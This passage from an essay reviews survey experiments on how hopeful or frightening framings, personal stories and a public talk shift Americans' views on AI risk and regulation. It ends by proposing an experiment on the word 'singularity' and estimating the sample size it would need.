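In the earliest of these framing experiments, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read a sentence saying that, according to some people, AI can "solve many of the world's problems". A second group read instead that, according to some people, it "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a control group read neither. Everyone then said how far they supported developing AI, funding research on it with public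 money, and banning it.

| Sentence shown | Average support for AI (0 to 4) |
|---|---|
| Hopeful | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Frightening | 2.41 |

People who read the hopeful sentence were more favourable to AI than people who read the frightening one, by 0.17 standard deviations. This means a typical person in the hopeful group was more favourable than about 57 per cent of the frightening group, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Chance would not easily explain this gap, but neither sentence had a clear effect compared with no sentence at all.

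Bingaman and colleagues also showed some people pictures, but images of the Terminator and another murderous film robot had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw these robots with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful one. These are the extremes of sixteen combinations, so the gap probably exaggerates the effect. The results give only limited support to Musk's and Diamandis's belief that Hollywood taught people to fear AI. However, a two-hour film might affect people more than a photograph, which may only remind them of what they already think.

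Longer texts had a larger effect. Hou and colleagues chose frightening articles for their fifth group partly because of an American experiment from May 2024. About 3,000 people in that experiment read a brief definition of AI, either alone or followed by a mock news article of just over 400 words. The hopeful article described how AI would improve health care, make streets safer and tailor lessons to each child. The frightening one covered the same subjects but focused on the risks of errors, surveillance and pupils never learning to write.

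People then rated AI's likely effect on jobs, health, safety, education and quality of life, from 1 for definitely negative to 7 for definitely positive. The hopeful article raised the average by 0.40 points and the frightening one lowered it by 0.80. This fits the general finding that bad news tends to affect people more than good news. But there was only one article of each kind, so the frightening one may simply have been better written.

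The frightening article also increased support for federal regulation of AI, by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and lowered trust in science generally. The hopeful article did not reduce support for regulation. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The people who remained in the other two groups may therefore have been more attentive than the control group, which could explain part of the differences between them.

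Hopeful claims about a narrower subject, AI's effect on the environment, can reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either that AI would help the environment or that it would harm it. The positive message made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to see the government subsidise AI-enabled technology. The negative message increased support for regulation.

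These hopeful texts were modest compared with the utopian frame that Kurzweil or Altman uses. The benefits they described were better diagnoses and a cleaner environment, not the end of death or work. A larger promise might inspire people more, or they might not believe it.

### Putting the reader in the story

The singularity is hard to imagine because nobody has lived through anything like it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues tried to make distant events easier to imagine by having people write about them as part of their own lives, with help from an AI system. Participants answered questions about their circumstances, and the system wrote an opening scene to fit, then suggested the next few words whenever they paused. Neither of the two experiments was about AI risk.

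The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing about a future in which they had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. A second group read a professionally written story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy, and a third used the same writing system as the first to write about an unrelated subject, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, was about an attack on satellites that disrupted everyday life.

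The table shows how much more the personal stories changed people's answers than the alternatives did, in standard deviations. "Closeness" means how relevant people found the issue to their own lives.

| Subject and outcome | Compared with a written story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (may be chance) |
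| Satellites: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The personal stories made both issues feel closer by nearly the same amount, but changed policy opinions much more on satellites than on science. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggested that people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage in the previous two years. They didn't test this explanation directly, but in both experiments the stories tended to have larger effects on people who knew less about the subject.

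If they are right, a personal story about superintelligence would probably have influenced people's policy views more in 2016 than it would now. By late 2026 AI was in the news every day, and most Americans had an opinion about it. Such a story might still make the danger feel closer.

Vivid detail had drawbacks too. The 14-month wait helped some people picture the consequences, but others found it unbelievable. One participant called the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Some became so absorbed in their own predicament that they forgot about the policy. A story about one family's life after the singularity could fail in the same ways.

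### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of the audience at the beginning and end. Soares was therefore both the speaker and one of the two researchers. The study was not an experiment in the sense used above, because attendance was not assigned and there was no control group.

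About 180 people came, and 89 answered both polls. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The change was smaller than it looks from those two figures. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40 to 60 per cent and 60 to 80 per cent, so the median, which is the middle person's answer, can jump by 20 points even if most people don't change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

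Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so having more room to rise does not explain the newcomers' larger change. The experts may have given more weight to the counterarguments, as Kestin and Soares suggested, or may have heard everything before. Two people are too few to show that an event like this makes experts less worried.

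People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already, and this audience started with a median of 50 per cent. The median among the Americans in the AI Impacts polls was 11 per cent, though that question did not ask people to assume that companies would be left alone. Some attendees may also have felt that they ought to agree with the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first poll. If those who left or lost interest were the ones the speaker had failed to persuade, the average rise is too high.

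Two other studies found that people became more concerned about AI after reading about it. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), blog readers' concern about AI risk rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale after they read persuasive essays. In a small pilot study by Wilson, 52 per cent of people said they had become moderately or much more concerned after spending about three minutes on an article about superintelligence. Asking people how much their opinion has changed is less reliable than asking for it before and after, because they have to remember what they used to think.

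### From worry to action

Someone may raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 5 to 10 per cent without feeling more afraid, and may feel afraid without wanting a new law. The table separates these outcomes in the studies and covers only texts and talks that warned of danger.

| What researchers measured | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction or loss of power | Up 1.3 points after a short argument, 6 after the Harvard event | Same people, before and after |
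| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | Up about a quarter-point out of 5 after headlines | Control group |
| Concern about AI risk | Up half a point out of 10 after essays | Before and after |
| Strong agreement that extinction risk should be a global priority | Up from 73 to 85 per cent at Harvard | Same people, before and after |
| Support for federal regulation | Up 0.2 points out of 7 after an article | Control group |

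Emotion is the least well measured of these outcomes. "Concern" mixes a feeling with a judgement, since a person can be concerned about a risk without feeling anxious. Hoes and Gilardi asked about people's feelings towards AI in one of their experiments but do not report the answers in their main text.

There is some evidence about priorities. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. There were 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw four at a time and picked the most and the least compelling, 15 times over. A simple score for a message in a test of this kind is

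score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

This method forces people to choose, whereas the rating scales in the headline experiments let them say they were worried about everything. Messages about jobs came first, messages about children also did well, and messages about existential risk came last of the six themes. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth.

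Trippenbach and colleagues explained this by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about events unlike anything in their own lives. Any of these may be true, but the ranking can't show which. People may also have ranked extinction last because they think it unlikely, as the headline experiments suggest. The test compared messages only with one another, so the last-ranked message may still persuade someone who hears no other. Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI. This gives them an interest in finding the most effective message, but no obvious interest in which message that is.

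People who say a message would make them sign a petition may not sign it. In two other experiments, with nearly 18,000 people in total, researchers used AI to persuade people to back various petitions. A persuasion method's effect on support for a petition did not predict its effect on the number of people who signed. Hoes and Gilardi also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI development, but left the result out of their main text. So there is fair evidence that frightening stories slightly increase support for regulation, but very little that they lead people to campaign for it.

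### How long do the effects last?

In most of these studies, people gave their final answers minutes after reading or hearing the material. Bingaman and colleagues and Ashkinaze and colleagues both recommended that later studies follow people for longer. Opinions that change within minutes may change back within days. But people encounter stories about AI hundreds of times a year, so many small effects could add up.

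Outside a survey, people also hear both sides. The Americans who read both of Bingaman's sentences gave answers close to the control group's, and counterarguments reversed the effect in the AI Impacts poll. At Harvard, estimates rose even though Kestin had argued the other side, but the speaker could answer him. When Altman promises a gentle singularity and Hinton warns of extinction in the same week, the two messages may largely cancel out, or people may believe the speaker they already trusted.

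### The experiment still to do

None of these studies tested the word "singularity", and none compared an account of the end of the human era with the same account without that idea. Bingaman's sentence about "the end of humanity" comes close, but it had no clear effect compared with no sentence at all. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines were only about existential threats, and they raised people's ratings of AI's capabilities. The longer articles mixed several dangers, such as blackmail, false information, surveillance and lost jobs, so their results don't show which part worried people. No study separated the four kinds of end. The AI Impacts and Harvard polls combined extinction and a severe loss of power in a single question, although people might feel differently about dying and about living comfortably under machines.

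Most of the frightening and hopeful texts also differed in their facts, which researchers would have to keep the same to test the frame alone. They could use the two accounts of Ana, the cancer researcher whose job goes to machines. They could tell half the readers of each account that these events are "the singularity" and leave the word out for the other half. All the readers would then estimate how likely such a future is, say how they feel about it, rank it against other problems and have the chance to write to a politician. The researchers would also need to ask what readers assumed would happen to Ana next, and to question them again a month later.

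Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people in each. If the word "singularity" mattered as much as the choice between Bingaman's two sentences, with *d* at 0.17, this comes to about 540 people per group. An effect half as large would take about 2,200 per group, which is still fewer people in total than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.
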